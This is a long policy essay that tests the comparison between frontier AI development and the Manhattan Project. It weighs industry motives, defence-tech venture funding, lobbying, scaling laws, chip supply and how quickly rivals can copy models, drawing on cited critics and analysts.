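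Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. But the delay mainly sets back Anthropic, and the United States as a whole loses much less of its lead because the other American companies can keep going.

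Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but say people must stay in charge of it. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

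Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A number would make an agreement easier to check. But perplexity doesn't capture everything a model can do once its developers have trained it further and given it tools, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous.

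Supporters of a race usually reply that if one side slows down, the other will take the lead. The agreement President Trump reached with technology companies at the White House in September roughly reflected this view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei reads the agreement more generously, and notes that it encouraged companies to take steps similar to his own plan for outside evaluators.

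The reply is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone. Katzke and Futerman would agree, since in a trust dilemma a country that expects its rival to race should race too. The reply is much weaker against Amodei, who wants to keep the lead and use some of it. A lead of six to twelve months gives the United States time to check that its models are safe, but it adds no safety if each American company refuses to slow down because of the others.

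Amodei's plan depends on the companies slowing down together, so he wants a law. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but without a law its competitors could carry on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

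## The case that the comparison serves the industry

Amodei and Altman each run a company that any limit on AI would affect, so people are quick to suspect their motives. In a Financial Times column in October 2026, before the two men's latest proposals, the economic historian Adam Tooze wrote that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe, many people assumed that they wanted regulations to protect a fragile monopoly (Tooze, 2026, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, "AI is not the new Manhattan Project").

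Tooze and other critics of the industry are wary of the people who want to race. They think the comparison to the Manhattan Project makes a commercial venture seem like a wartime duty. Defence-tech firms such as Anduril can use that impression to win orders, and frontier AI developers, who sell mostly to civilians, can use it to get subsidies and fend off regulation.

### From search and advertising

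Tooze regards the Manhattan Project as a model of industrial policy run by state experts, and as the start of an era of government-funded research at big universities. AI, by contrast, developed inside private companies, from the technology and business of search engines and advertising, while research spending was shifting from the public sector to the private. The companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race towards AGI got more expensive. As a result, a technology that might endanger everyone now depends partly on risky bonds and elaborate financing.

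DuPont built the Manhattan Project's plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the plutonium. Investors in an AI company, by contrast, expect to own the product and profit from it.

Tooze may draw the line between public and private too sharply. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, helped pay for the early internet, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also traces Google and Apple's Siri to its support. Profiting from fear of a rival isn't new either. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who did their best to keep Washington alarmed. But those contractors didn't own the bomb. An official who compares AI to the Manhattan Project gives privately owned technology the prestige of a public project.

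Critics disagree about why the comparison appeals to people. Tooze thinks the tragedy is part of the attraction, because Los Alamos makes the whole business look grave but reassuring, with brilliant people who wrestled with their consciences and helped to win a just war. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the industry leaves the tragedy out. Schwarz (2025) writes in *When War Becomes a Tech Product* that the Manhattan Project has turned from a cautionary tale into "a blueprint for action". Tooze's description fits Karp, who quotes Oppenheimer on having "known sin", while Schwarz's fits the congressional commission, which treated the project mainly as a model for contracts and funding.

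### What venture capital needs from the Pentagon

The larger argument of *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) is about how start-ups raise money. A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, insurers and rich people, buys stakes in young companies, and usually has to sell them within about ten years. Most of the companies fail or disappoint. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 per cent of deals produce 60 per cent of the returns, so a winner may have to grow 50 or 100 times in value to make up for the rest. Each start-up also has to raise more money every 12 to 18 months, and the company should be worth more each time.

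Defence used to suit this model badly. Investors could hope to sell a software start-up to a bigger company for a multiple of 10 or 15, but a prime contractor would usually pay a multiple of one or two. The Pentagon also took 18 to 24 months to finalise most contracts, long enough for a start-up to run out of money. So a fund that invests in weapons has to find companies that could grow as big as the primes, and it needs the Pentagon to buy quickly and in bulk.

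Schwarz argues that investors have set about creating this customer by lobbying, going to court, and telling stories about urgency, crisis and patriotism. For them to profit, a war with China only has to seem plausible until they have sold their stakes, though some would also gain from an actual war. Glickman reports that in 2023 a representative of America's Frontier Fund, a venture firm that Thiel and Schmidt back, told investors that "a kinetic event in the Pacific" (meaning a war) would multiply the value of the firm's investments by ten overnight.

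People in the defence tech industry agree that much of its value rests on expectations. Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, found investors valuing early-stage companies at 17 to 50 times their revenue, or more. Anduril's Schimpf told a conference in June that there was "a bit of a bubble". His co-founder Trae Stephens thinks investors are pricing the market as though there will be 20 Andurils, according to Fortune (2026). Both men have an interest in saying so, because easy funding for competitors is bad for Anduril. Anduril's own valuation had doubled in about a year, to $61 billion.

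In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) argues that the habits of these investors are spreading to the armed forces. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, told an a16z event in 2024 that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she made an exception for the law and the Constitution. A Pentagon guidebook on prototypes recommends failing fast and cheaply. The Army has a "10X Platoon", named after the investors' term for a tenfold gain. Schwarz also notes that Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, has turned an acquisition programme into a "portfolio" and said that "we are capitalists after all".

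She worries about who suffers when mistakes happen. A fund can lose money on most of its investments and still do well. If a targeting system makes mistakes at anything like that rate, it kills the wrong people, who never agreed to take the risk.

However, borrowed vocabulary is weak evidence that soldiers have adopted a new way of fighting. Groves also worked in a hurry and tolerated failure on the Manhattan Project, as with the magnets at Oak Ridge, and he did not learn this from venture capitalists.

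Schwarz has a better case that some of the present hurry comes from investors' deadlines. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme that promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Schimpf had proposed the same period to Congress that year, and investors give start-ups roughly that long to show progress before the next round of funding. The match could be a coincidence. Either way, Replicator missed its target. Glickman writes that the first deliveries were reportedly in the hundreds, and that some systems were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity.

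### Restraint as disloyalty

Military orders matter less to the developers of frontier AI. Phenomenal World (2026) suggests that technology firms want Pentagon contracts to solve AI's "profitability problem". But the deals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed with the Pentagon in 2025 were worth $200 million each, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. That would be a tiny share of revenue for a company like Google.

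A bigger benefit to the companies is a government that helps them and leaves them alone. In *The Great AI Grift*, Glickman, Kak and Myers West (2026) argue that once people see AI as an arms race, any restraint on the companies looks "plainly unpatriotic", like blocking the Manhattan Project. (Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry.) They list what the companies have received in this climate, including state and local tax breaks for data centres and a $1 billion federal loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft. The White House is also trying to override state laws on AI.

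Glickman and colleagues see a precedent in the 1980s, when Japanese chip makers were overtaking American ones. Intel, Fairchild and others sent lobbyists to warn the Reagan administration that national security was at stake. The government responded with subsidies and exemptions from antitrust law, and threatened sanctions to win American producers a fifth of the Japanese market. They think these favours allowed Intel to monopolise its field and then stagnate. In 2025 the government took a 10 per cent stake in the company to shore it up.

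But in her own essay, Glickman credits the same government support with helping Intel beat its Japanese competitors, and says Intel was leading the industry in advanced chips by 1992. The chip makers appealed to national security out of self-interest and got help that worked, at least for a time. That is a reason to attach conditions to the help, but it doesn't show that the appeal was false.

Their case also treats AGI as speculative. In April 2026 they could cite a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts doubted that the current approach would produce it, but the acceleration that METR has since found at Anthropic makes that doubt harder to sustain.

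Glickman complains that the defence-tech firms praise the wartime economy but misremember it. Sankar says that "it was founders" who won, and names the aircraft maker Jack Northrop and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. Glickman gives most of the credit to the state. The War Production Board made whiskey distillers divert 60 per cent of their production to industrial alcohol, and a government corporation built about 30 per cent of the factory capacity that mobilisation depended on. Business leaders resented taking orders, and after the war they tried to make everyone forget that they had.

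She adds that none of the firms that praise industrial policy seriously protested in public when the Trump administration cut research and the government's ability to plan. This charge is fair to Sankar, who wants to revive the American industrial base, but less fair to Schimpf, who told Congress that he didn't want centralised industrial policy.

Libertarians criticise the same firms for a different reason. Glickman wants more public planning, while Matthew Petti, reviewing Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death* for Reason, objects that military spending is drawing technology companies away from consumers. The venture capitalist Clayton Williams told Weinberger that five years ago all his drone companies were trying to sell deliveries to Walmart, and that they now get 90 per cent of their revenue from the military. The Bulletin found a similar case in Sion Power, which made batteries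 for electric cars and has switched to military drones.

Karp would call this move to defence work progress, because he thinks engineers waste their talents on consumer apps. Petti's objection depends on what the public would otherwise have had. Consumers lost something if Williams's companies could have built a good delivery service, but very little if the companies went to the Pentagon because Walmart wasn't buying from them.

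### Lobbyists, donors and officials

In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an investigation by the journalist Bernice Yeung into nine AI companies. Each had recently won an award from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or owned a sizeable stake in a company that had. In the last fiscal year, more than $5.8 billion was earmarked for the nine companies' work with the Pentagon. Over a decade their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million. Between 2022 and 2024 the companies and their employees gave about 60 per cent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

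These figures show that the companies are seeking more influence, but not how much they have gained. Yeung chose companies that had won awards, or had a stake in a winner, so she can't compare them with companies that lobbied and lost. Lobbying was also bound to rise from a low base, because some companies that meet her test, such as Anthropic and xAI, are less than ten years old. The $5.8 billion is only about 0.6 per cent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion.

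The appointments are harder to dismiss. Yeung names several officials and advisers with ties to the industry:

| Name | Position | Tie to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Feinberg | Deputy secretary of defense | Co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors |
| Michael Obadal | Under secretary of the Army | Worked at Anduril |
| Michael Dodd | Assistant secretary of defense for critical technologies | Venture capital adviser |
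| Michael Kratsios | President's science adviser | Was an executive at Scale AI |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science council | Venture capitalist who invests in defence tech |
| Marc Andreessen | Member of the Defense Policy Board | Co-founded a16z |

Dodd has assured companies that if they move quickly, "the Department's checkbook is open". Schwarz cites a count of more than 50 former Pentagon officials working for venture firms.

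Executives from the prime contractors took senior Pentagon jobs before executives from Silicon Valley did. Glickman recalls that George W. Bush picked a former Northrop Grumman vice-president to run the Air Force and a former General Dynamics executive to run the Navy. The Pentagon also needs people who understand software if it wants to buy it, and an official's old job doesn't prove that any particular decision was corrupt.

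In at least one case, though, an investor, Sacks, visibly shaped a rule. The White House had floated an order on reviewing new AI models before their release. Sacks made changes, and Trump signed a softer version that asks companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days with a model. Glickman and colleagues say Sacks has kept stakes in nearly 450 companies that would benefit from the policies he recommends.

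### How big the boom is

The largest estimate of how much investors put into defence tech in 2025 is five times the smallest. The usual totals come from three companies that track start-ups. Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026) reports the PitchBook and CB Insights figures for 2024 and 2025, and The Washington Times (2026) reports the Crunchbase figures. Garfinkle gives PitchBook's figure for early 2026.

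| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | 27.2 | 49.1 | 19.8 (January to March) |
| CB Insights | 7.3 | 17.9 | |
| Crunchbase | | 9.6 | more than 14.6 (to mid-June) |

The estimates differ mainly because Crunchbase, PitchBook and CB Insights don't count the same companies. Crunchbase counts those that offer something for the military, national security or law enforcement. PitchBook also includes companies that sell mainly to civilians but whose technology has a military use. Its categories, set out in *Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2025), include biotechnology, wearable devices and energy storage. CB Insights also includes some of these "dual-use" companies, but classifies them differently.

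PitchBook's breakdown for the year to June 2025 shows how much this matters. Of the $54.8 billion total, $16.5 billion went to advanced computing and software, and $4.6 billion to renewable energy and storage. The "defense-specific" category, which includes missiles and directed-energy weapons, received less than $0.6 billion. Autonomous systems, which include drones, received $10.5 billion. Together, defense-specific technology and autonomous systems received about $11 billion, close to Crunchbase's total for 2025.

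PitchBook has also revised its estimates for earlier periods. In August 2025 it put investment in 2024 at $37.9 billion, but by January it had cut that to $27.2 billion. It raised its estimate for the first quarter of 2025 from $9.3 billion to about $17 billion. Deals reported late can raise a total, but a cut of more than 25% suggests that PitchBook reclassified some companies.

All three companies are growing rapidly, so the boom is real. But the largest total is a poor measure of how much money is going into weapons, and investors can cite it to show that the market is taking off as easily as critics can to show that it is out of control.

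### Whether the rhetoric had any effect

The comparison can't have caused the first part of the boom. According to figures PitchBook published in August 2025, investment rose from $17.9 billion in 2019 to $50.9 billion in 2021, then fell to $28.1 billion in 2023, the year of Karp's essay. (PitchBook may have revised these figures too.) The peak also came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

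The industry had also begun to change the Pentagon's buying habits much earlier. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for a chance to compete for launches, and Palantir sued the Army in 2016. The defence authorisation act for 2016 let the Pentagon move successful prototypes straight into production under "other transaction" agreements.

Investment has grown again since 2023, along with talk of a new Manhattan Project, but so have wars and military budgets. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights told Defense News that the war in Ukraine had fundamentally changed how venture capitalists saw defence. The whole start-up market also rose by 47 per cent in 2025, driven by AI. Aaron Jacobson, an investor at the venture firm NEA, had a simpler explanation. He told Garfinkle that other people started to believe they could succeed because Palantir and Anduril had.

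Saltzman also provides the best evidence that words made a difference. The number of firms actively investing in defence tech rose by 41 per cent in 2025, and he says mainstream investors dropped their ethical objections and began to describe the business as support for democratic values. They may just have wanted a respectable reason to do something profitable, but a fund that answers to pension trustees might not have been able to invest without one.

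The rhetoric has not worked well in Congress. In 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the industry would have welcomed. The ban should have had more support if restraint had come to look unpatriotic. Congress has also turned down the White House's main funding request for the Genesis Mission. The industry has done better with the executive branch, but it has friends in senior posts there, so it is hard to tell how much it needed the rhetoric.

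Researchers could test part of the critics' claim with a survey experiment that describes the same AI policy to two similar groups, calls it a new Manhattan Project for only one, and compares the groups' support. Schwarz, Glickman and AI Now's directors argue instead from speeches, documents and the order of events. Their evidence shows that the industry used this language and got much of what it wanted, but not whether one caused the other. A public survey wouldn't entirely settle that either, because a fairly small number of officials and legislators decide what the Pentagon buys.

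### Interested parties with a point

Greed could explain a call to speed up as easily as a call to slow down, so pointing to greed doesn't show which is right. Karp's admitted stake in the debate is a good reason to check his claims, but they could still be true.

The industry's complaint about procurement is largely true. Glickman herself writes that "few would contest" that the American defence business is in trouble, with too little competition and with costs and schedules out of control. The complaint also predates most of the companies making it. Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's defence secretary, said on 10 September 2001 that the Pentagon's rules had become so burdensome that many businesses refused to deal with it. Palantir later sued the Army for shutting it out of a competition and won.

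The newcomers are still small next to the five primes, which take about a third of the Pentagon's contract money. The Bulletin puts the primes' political spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars, against millions for the nine AI companies. The primes have an interest in keeping the old way of buying weapons, so anyone who discounts Anduril's arguments because Anduril would profit should discount the primes' arguments too. The rivalry is only partial, though, because the primes also invest in defence-tech start-ups through their own venture funds.

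The new firms aren't necessarily good suppliers just because they are right that the Pentagon buys badly. Glickman cites reports that American drones proved fragile in Ukraine and often failed when the Russians jammed them, so Ukrainian soldiers tended to prefer cheaper Chinese or home-made ones. In 2025 the Army's chief technology officer warned of a "very high risk" in a battlefield communications network that Anduril was developing, because the Army couldn't control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. The network was a prototype, and prototypes are meant to reveal such faults before soldiers depend on them. But many of the most highly valued companies haven't got much further than prototypes. Shield AI, which investors value at $12.7 billion, has military contracts but not yet a programme of record like Maven.

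## How closely AI development resembles the building of the bomb

The comparison could be accurate even if it serves the industry. In 2019, before most of the money arrived, the historian of science Martin and the philosopher Halina checked it against the wartime record in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argue that the bomb project had five advantages that AI lacked: scientists had already done the hard science, the technical problem was narrow, the world's experts had gathered in one country to work towards one goal, the money was nearly unlimited, and everyone involved was frightened of Hitler.

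Seven years later, some of those differences have shrunk, and the difference in money has reversed. The table leaves out the fear of Hitler, which depends on whether there is a rival, not on the technology.

| Feature | The bomb project | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science at the start | Physicists could explain fission | Training methods work, but nobody has a full theory of why |
| Finish | A bomb explodes | No agreed definition of AGI |
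| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Who pays | The US government | Mostly companies and their investors |
| Who employs the researchers | Laboratories and contractors under Army direction | Competing companies |
| Customers | One government | Businesses, consumers and governments |
| Time for a rival to catch up | Four years | Probably six to twelve months |

### The science and the finish

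Martin and Halina call it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. By 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of research, and most of its money went on engineering. They think a crash programme is a much riskier investment in a field whose principles are unknown or still changing.

Martin and Halina slightly overstate how settled the physics was. When the Army took over, nobody had produced a chain reaction. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another. The laboratory had to reorganise around implosion, a much harder method that squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. But the physicists could say exactly what was wrong and what a solution had to do, which is enough for Martin and Halina's argument.

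Physicists could estimate roughly how powerful a bomb would be before anyone had built one. AI researchers still have no comparable theory of intelligence. Martin and Halina point out that nobody has even a basic understanding of how animals learn and reason so flexibly. In 2019, that was a good reason to doubt that money could buy AGI. It is a weaker reason now, because companies have built models that do a growing share of an AI researcher's job without any such theory. The training process finds a solution and engineers then test what it can do, which gives them little advance warning of a model's abilities.

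AI development has no clear finish, and this difference from the Manhattan Project is harder to resolve. The test in New Mexico showed that the bomb worked. Martin and Halina note that researchers who study animals can't agree on what would show general intelligence, and expect the same problem with machines. Narrower goals, such as facial recognition or missile guidance, have clear tests of success, but they are pursued in many separate projects, none of which is comparable to the bomb on its own.

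The best candidate for an endpoint in AI development is probably AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028. OpenAI's agents are much better at some parts of that job than at others, so even this ability may arrive piecemeal, and people could disagree for years about whether it has been achieved.

### Whether AGI is a large engineering effort away

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how anyone could tell that an effort the size of the Manhattan Project had become enough to build AGI. They argue that if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its output on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later, scientists could divide the work into jobs, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that separate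 teams could do at the same time.

Levin and Maas describe this change as growth in the problem's "surface area". A problem with a small surface area needs a few brilliant people to have ideas in sequence, and more staff won't help much. They say the field is on a "runway" once the surface area is large enough for a huge budget to finish the job within several years.

Levin and Maas consider three possibilities for AGI. Researchers may need further basic discoveries before they reach the "runway", the stage at which heavy spending could speed up the work. The field may already be on the runway, if making existing models bigger is enough. Or there may be no runway, because the last step is a single cheap discovery that more money could not have sped up. In 2020 the pair thought the first possibility most likely.

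The difference matters because governments could change their behaviour suddenly. As long as a sprint to AGI looks impossible, they lose little by cooperating. Once it looks possible, each may start at once because it thinks its rival can sprint too, even if the science isn't ready. Levin and Maas proposed six signs to help people see this coming. They didn't say how to weigh them, and in late 2026 the signs are mixed.

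Researchers have no agreed list of sub-problems that would produce AGI if they were all solved. Developers can name weaknesses in current models, and OpenAI's success rates show where its agents fail, but nobody can show that fixing those failures would be enough.

Levin and Maas also look for a "production function", a formula that connects what goes into AI with what comes out. Part of one already existed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as computing power, *C*, grows:

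error ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cuts a model's error by about 11 per cent. This is useful to someone planning a data centre, but no equally reliable formula predicts from a lower error whether the model can do a particular job.

The sign that has changed most is how far progress depends on capital. Levin and Maas observed that hiring twice as many researchers doesn't produce twice as many discoveries, so money helps most where progress depends on equipment. But a company whose AI does research can get more research by buying chips. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that this has begun, although its estimate of the speed-up is rough.

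AI development has fewer independent approaches than the number of companies suggests. Groves backed ways of making bomb material that relied on different physics, so the failure of one was little reason to expect the others to fail. The leading AI companies all train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. Having several companies protects against bad management at one, but gives little protection against a flaw in the method they share.

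Fast feedback would also make a sprint easier, because researchers could test and correct ideas quickly. AI researchers get fast feedback on tasks a computer can check, as it often can in programming, but slower feedback on work that people take months to judge. Training a frontier model is also slow.

The last sign is what companies and governments do. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas inferred that nobody had made a convincing case that AGI was close. Laboratories have since secured that money, which by the same reasoning is evidence that someone has made the case. It's weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020, because a company can now build a data centre just to serve paying customers. Washington is behaving as though there were no runway, or as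 though it hadn't noticed one, since Congress hasn't funded the AGI programme that its own commission recommended.

On balance, AI looks much nearer than it did in 2020 to the "runway", the point at which a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could greatly speed up progress, and it may already have reached it. The strongest evidence is that computing power can now substitute for some research staff. The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody can list the remaining steps. AI developers are in a worse position than Groves was in 1942, though a better one than nuclear physicists were in 1932.

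### The price of a Manhattan Project today

Levin and Maas expected that only a few of the richest governments could afford such a sprint. At its peak the bomb project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in a year, which they converted to roughly $80 billion in 2020. The American economy now produces about $32 trillion a year, so the same share would be

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion.

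Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are on course for more than $600 billion in combined capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, based on the forecasts and spending rates they reported early in the year.

| Spending | Billions of dollars | Compared with $128 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' pledges to the Genesis Mission | More than 5 | About one twenty-fifth |
| Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and joint command and control | 58.5 | Just under half |
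| Four technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | More than 600 | Nearly five times |

The comparison overstates Genesis's funding, because the agencies didn't promise to spend the whole $5 billion in one year and little of it is demonstrably new. Even with the full $5 billion counted, Genesis has about 4 per cent of the money implied by Trump's description of it as a successor to the Manhattan Project.

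The result depends on how the bomb project's cost is converted into today's dollars. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* adjusts for inflation and puts the cost of the entire project at around $30 billion, which the four companies spend in less than three weeks. Scaling by the project's share of economic output gives a much larger figure because the economy has grown so much since the war. Scaling by its share of federal spending, which was 1 per cent, gives about $70 billion. Adjusting for inflation is the right way to measure what the project cost, while the share of output is a better measure of how much the country gave up for it.

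None of these methods accounts for wartime shortages. Groves needed copper, steel and skilled workers that other parts of the war effort also wanted, and a high priority rating was often more useful to him than money. The companies' $600 billion pays for more than the search for AGI. Much of it goes to running AI products that people already use, and some to ordinary cloud computing and warehouses. Because the companies compete, they also pay several times over for similar work.

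AI development also differs from the bomb project in its funding and ownership. Groves's budget didn't depend on sales, but investors may stop paying for data centres if AI earns less than they expect. Tooze worries about this dependence on financial markets. A commentary on Genesis in the South China Morning Post argues that the American state has gone from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant", because it owned the bomb project outright but has to borrow much of what it needs for AI.

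Levin and Maas loosely defined a Manhattan-sized effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. That definition is now almost impossible to meet, because the four companies spend an average of about $150 billion each, and ten times that would exceed the Pentagon's entire request for 2027. If the US government spent $128 billion a year on AGI, it would match the burden of the bomb project but add only about a fifth to what the four companies already spend.

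Money is therefore a weak argument for a national programme. A better one is that the government could pool the companies' chips, which are now split between competitors, and use them all on one problem. This is close to the merger Aschenbrenner expects. It would cost the Treasury little but badly hurt the companies' customers, who would have to do without the chips.

### Chips and uranium

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and a developer can't train a frontier model without them. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies around 10 per cent. He regards this as a bigger American advantage than the quality of the models.

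But Sastry and colleagues found that the likeness is limited, in a study discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material. And once a developer releases a trained model, people can use it without repeating the training, which has no direct parallel in nuclear weapons. A country that stole the complete design of the bomb in 1945 still needed uranium or plutonium to build one, whereas a country that copies a model needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than it took to train.

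Chips can also be reused, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. A data centre can train one model, serve customers with it and then train the next. This makes a national programme easier to start, because the data centres already exist, and harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

### The people who build it

In the 1930s many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States and joined a strong younger generation of Americans, creating a concentration of expertise that Martin and Halina call historically unusual. The war then let the government direct nearly all the relevant people towards the bomb. AI has many talented researchers, but in 2019 they worked for companies with different aims. Martin and Halina thought many advocates of AI development would be aghast at the idea of taking researchers from their jobs and shutting them away in a remote government laboratory.

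AI talent is more concentrated than it was, because a handful of companies now employ many of the leading researchers. But these researchers still work for competing companies, and they can resign. If a government ordered them to move to a remote site like Los Alamos, some of the most valuable might retire instead. Levin and Maas point out that a sprint wouldn't have to take this form, since a government could secretly support private companies and leave the work spread over many sites. If AI does more of the research, the government will also have less need to recruit researchers.

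Manhattan Project physicists and AI developers may be most alike in their reasons for continuing. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2026) asks why people at AI companies keep building something that many of them think might destroy civilisation. He searched Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the physicists' reasons and found them "eerily similar" to AI developers' arguments. He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, someone is extremely likely to build it.

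The similarity supports the comparison, and because it concerns the builders' psychology, it doesn't depend on how chips resemble uranium. But "extremely likely" is a strong conclusion to draw from one case. Rhodes wrote about people who did build the weapon, and a history of scientists who decided against building one would attract much less attention. The physicists were also working in the middle of a world war and had no financial stake in the bomb.

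Martin and Halina find one strong likeness, which concerns what happened after the technical success. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago urged the government, in the Franck Report, not to use the bomb militarily. They foresaw an arms race, greater international tension and a loss of American moral authority. The government used the bomb anyway. Martin and Halina conclude that specialists who are good at creating a technology often have little influence over what others do with it, and they expect the same of AI. They would count AI as a success only if people managed it well, and they aren't sure the Manhattan Project succeeded by that standard.

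### Customers

Many critics reject the comparison because AI, unlike the bomb, has civilian uses in almost every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that it's a mistake to base AI policy on the comparison, because a general-purpose technology is fundamentally different from nuclear technology. Lawfare blames the Manhattan Project framing for the belief that AGI will be a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence gives one country a decisive advantage. In Lawfare's view, the country that puts AI to the best use will gain more than the country that invents it.

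Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. It developed piecemeal, mostly in private hands, while people argued about its form and who should control it. Its effects were widespread but diffuse, and it needed regulation before it could work at large scale. They admit that the grid is a duller comparison, but think this would be good for AI because talk of nuclear weapons encourages people to imagine either utopia or catastrophe.

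The electricity grid is a good comparison for the way AI is spreading through the economy but a poor one for the fears about superintelligence, because power stations can't help design better power stations, as AI might help design better AI. Someone who takes Aschenbrenner's forecast seriously could accept the comparison for AI up to now and still expect it to stop being accurate within a few years. So the critics' point about civilian uses doesn't refute the wonder-weapon theory unless they also show that AI won't rapidly improve itself.

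Selling AI to civilians also changes how it would cause harm. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that nuclear weapons kill directly, while a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it. A government can keep a bomb in a guarded bunker, but an AI company makes money by letting strangers use its product. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, similarly argues for thinking of AI as a nuclear winter, whose effects would cascade through many systems in uncertain ways, rather than as a sudden nuclear attack.

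Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to the Manhattan Project framing in particular. In her view, the US government needs space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. The Manhattan Project is an odd model for that because it put speed before almost everything else.

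### How fast rivals can copy the result

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. Spies at Los Alamos had given it detailed information about the American design, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project, did not test a bomb until 1952.

AI companies' leads are much shorter. Amodei estimates that the best American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers also make the best open-weight models, which trail the leading American models by some months. Anyone can download these models' weights, so nobody has to steal them. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay on problems with the nuclear comparison, which Gibbons quotes, the nuclear-policy analysts Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability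 that anyone can use and improve.

Existing abilities also get cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today will cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. Some prices have fallen faster. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

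Bomb material has never become cheap in this way. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, now treats material containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. By contrast, if the number of chips needed to run an AI model fell as fast as Epoch's prices, a job that takes 13,000 chips this year would take 77 in two years. Limits on chip exports could therefore delay a rival's access to a particular AI ability, but probably not for long.

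However, Epoch's figures measure the price of using AI, not what a rival would have to spend to build the best model. Older capabilities can become available to everyone while the leader stays ahead. A six-month lead may even be worth more than it used to be. If the leader is improving twice as fast as before, it now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year.

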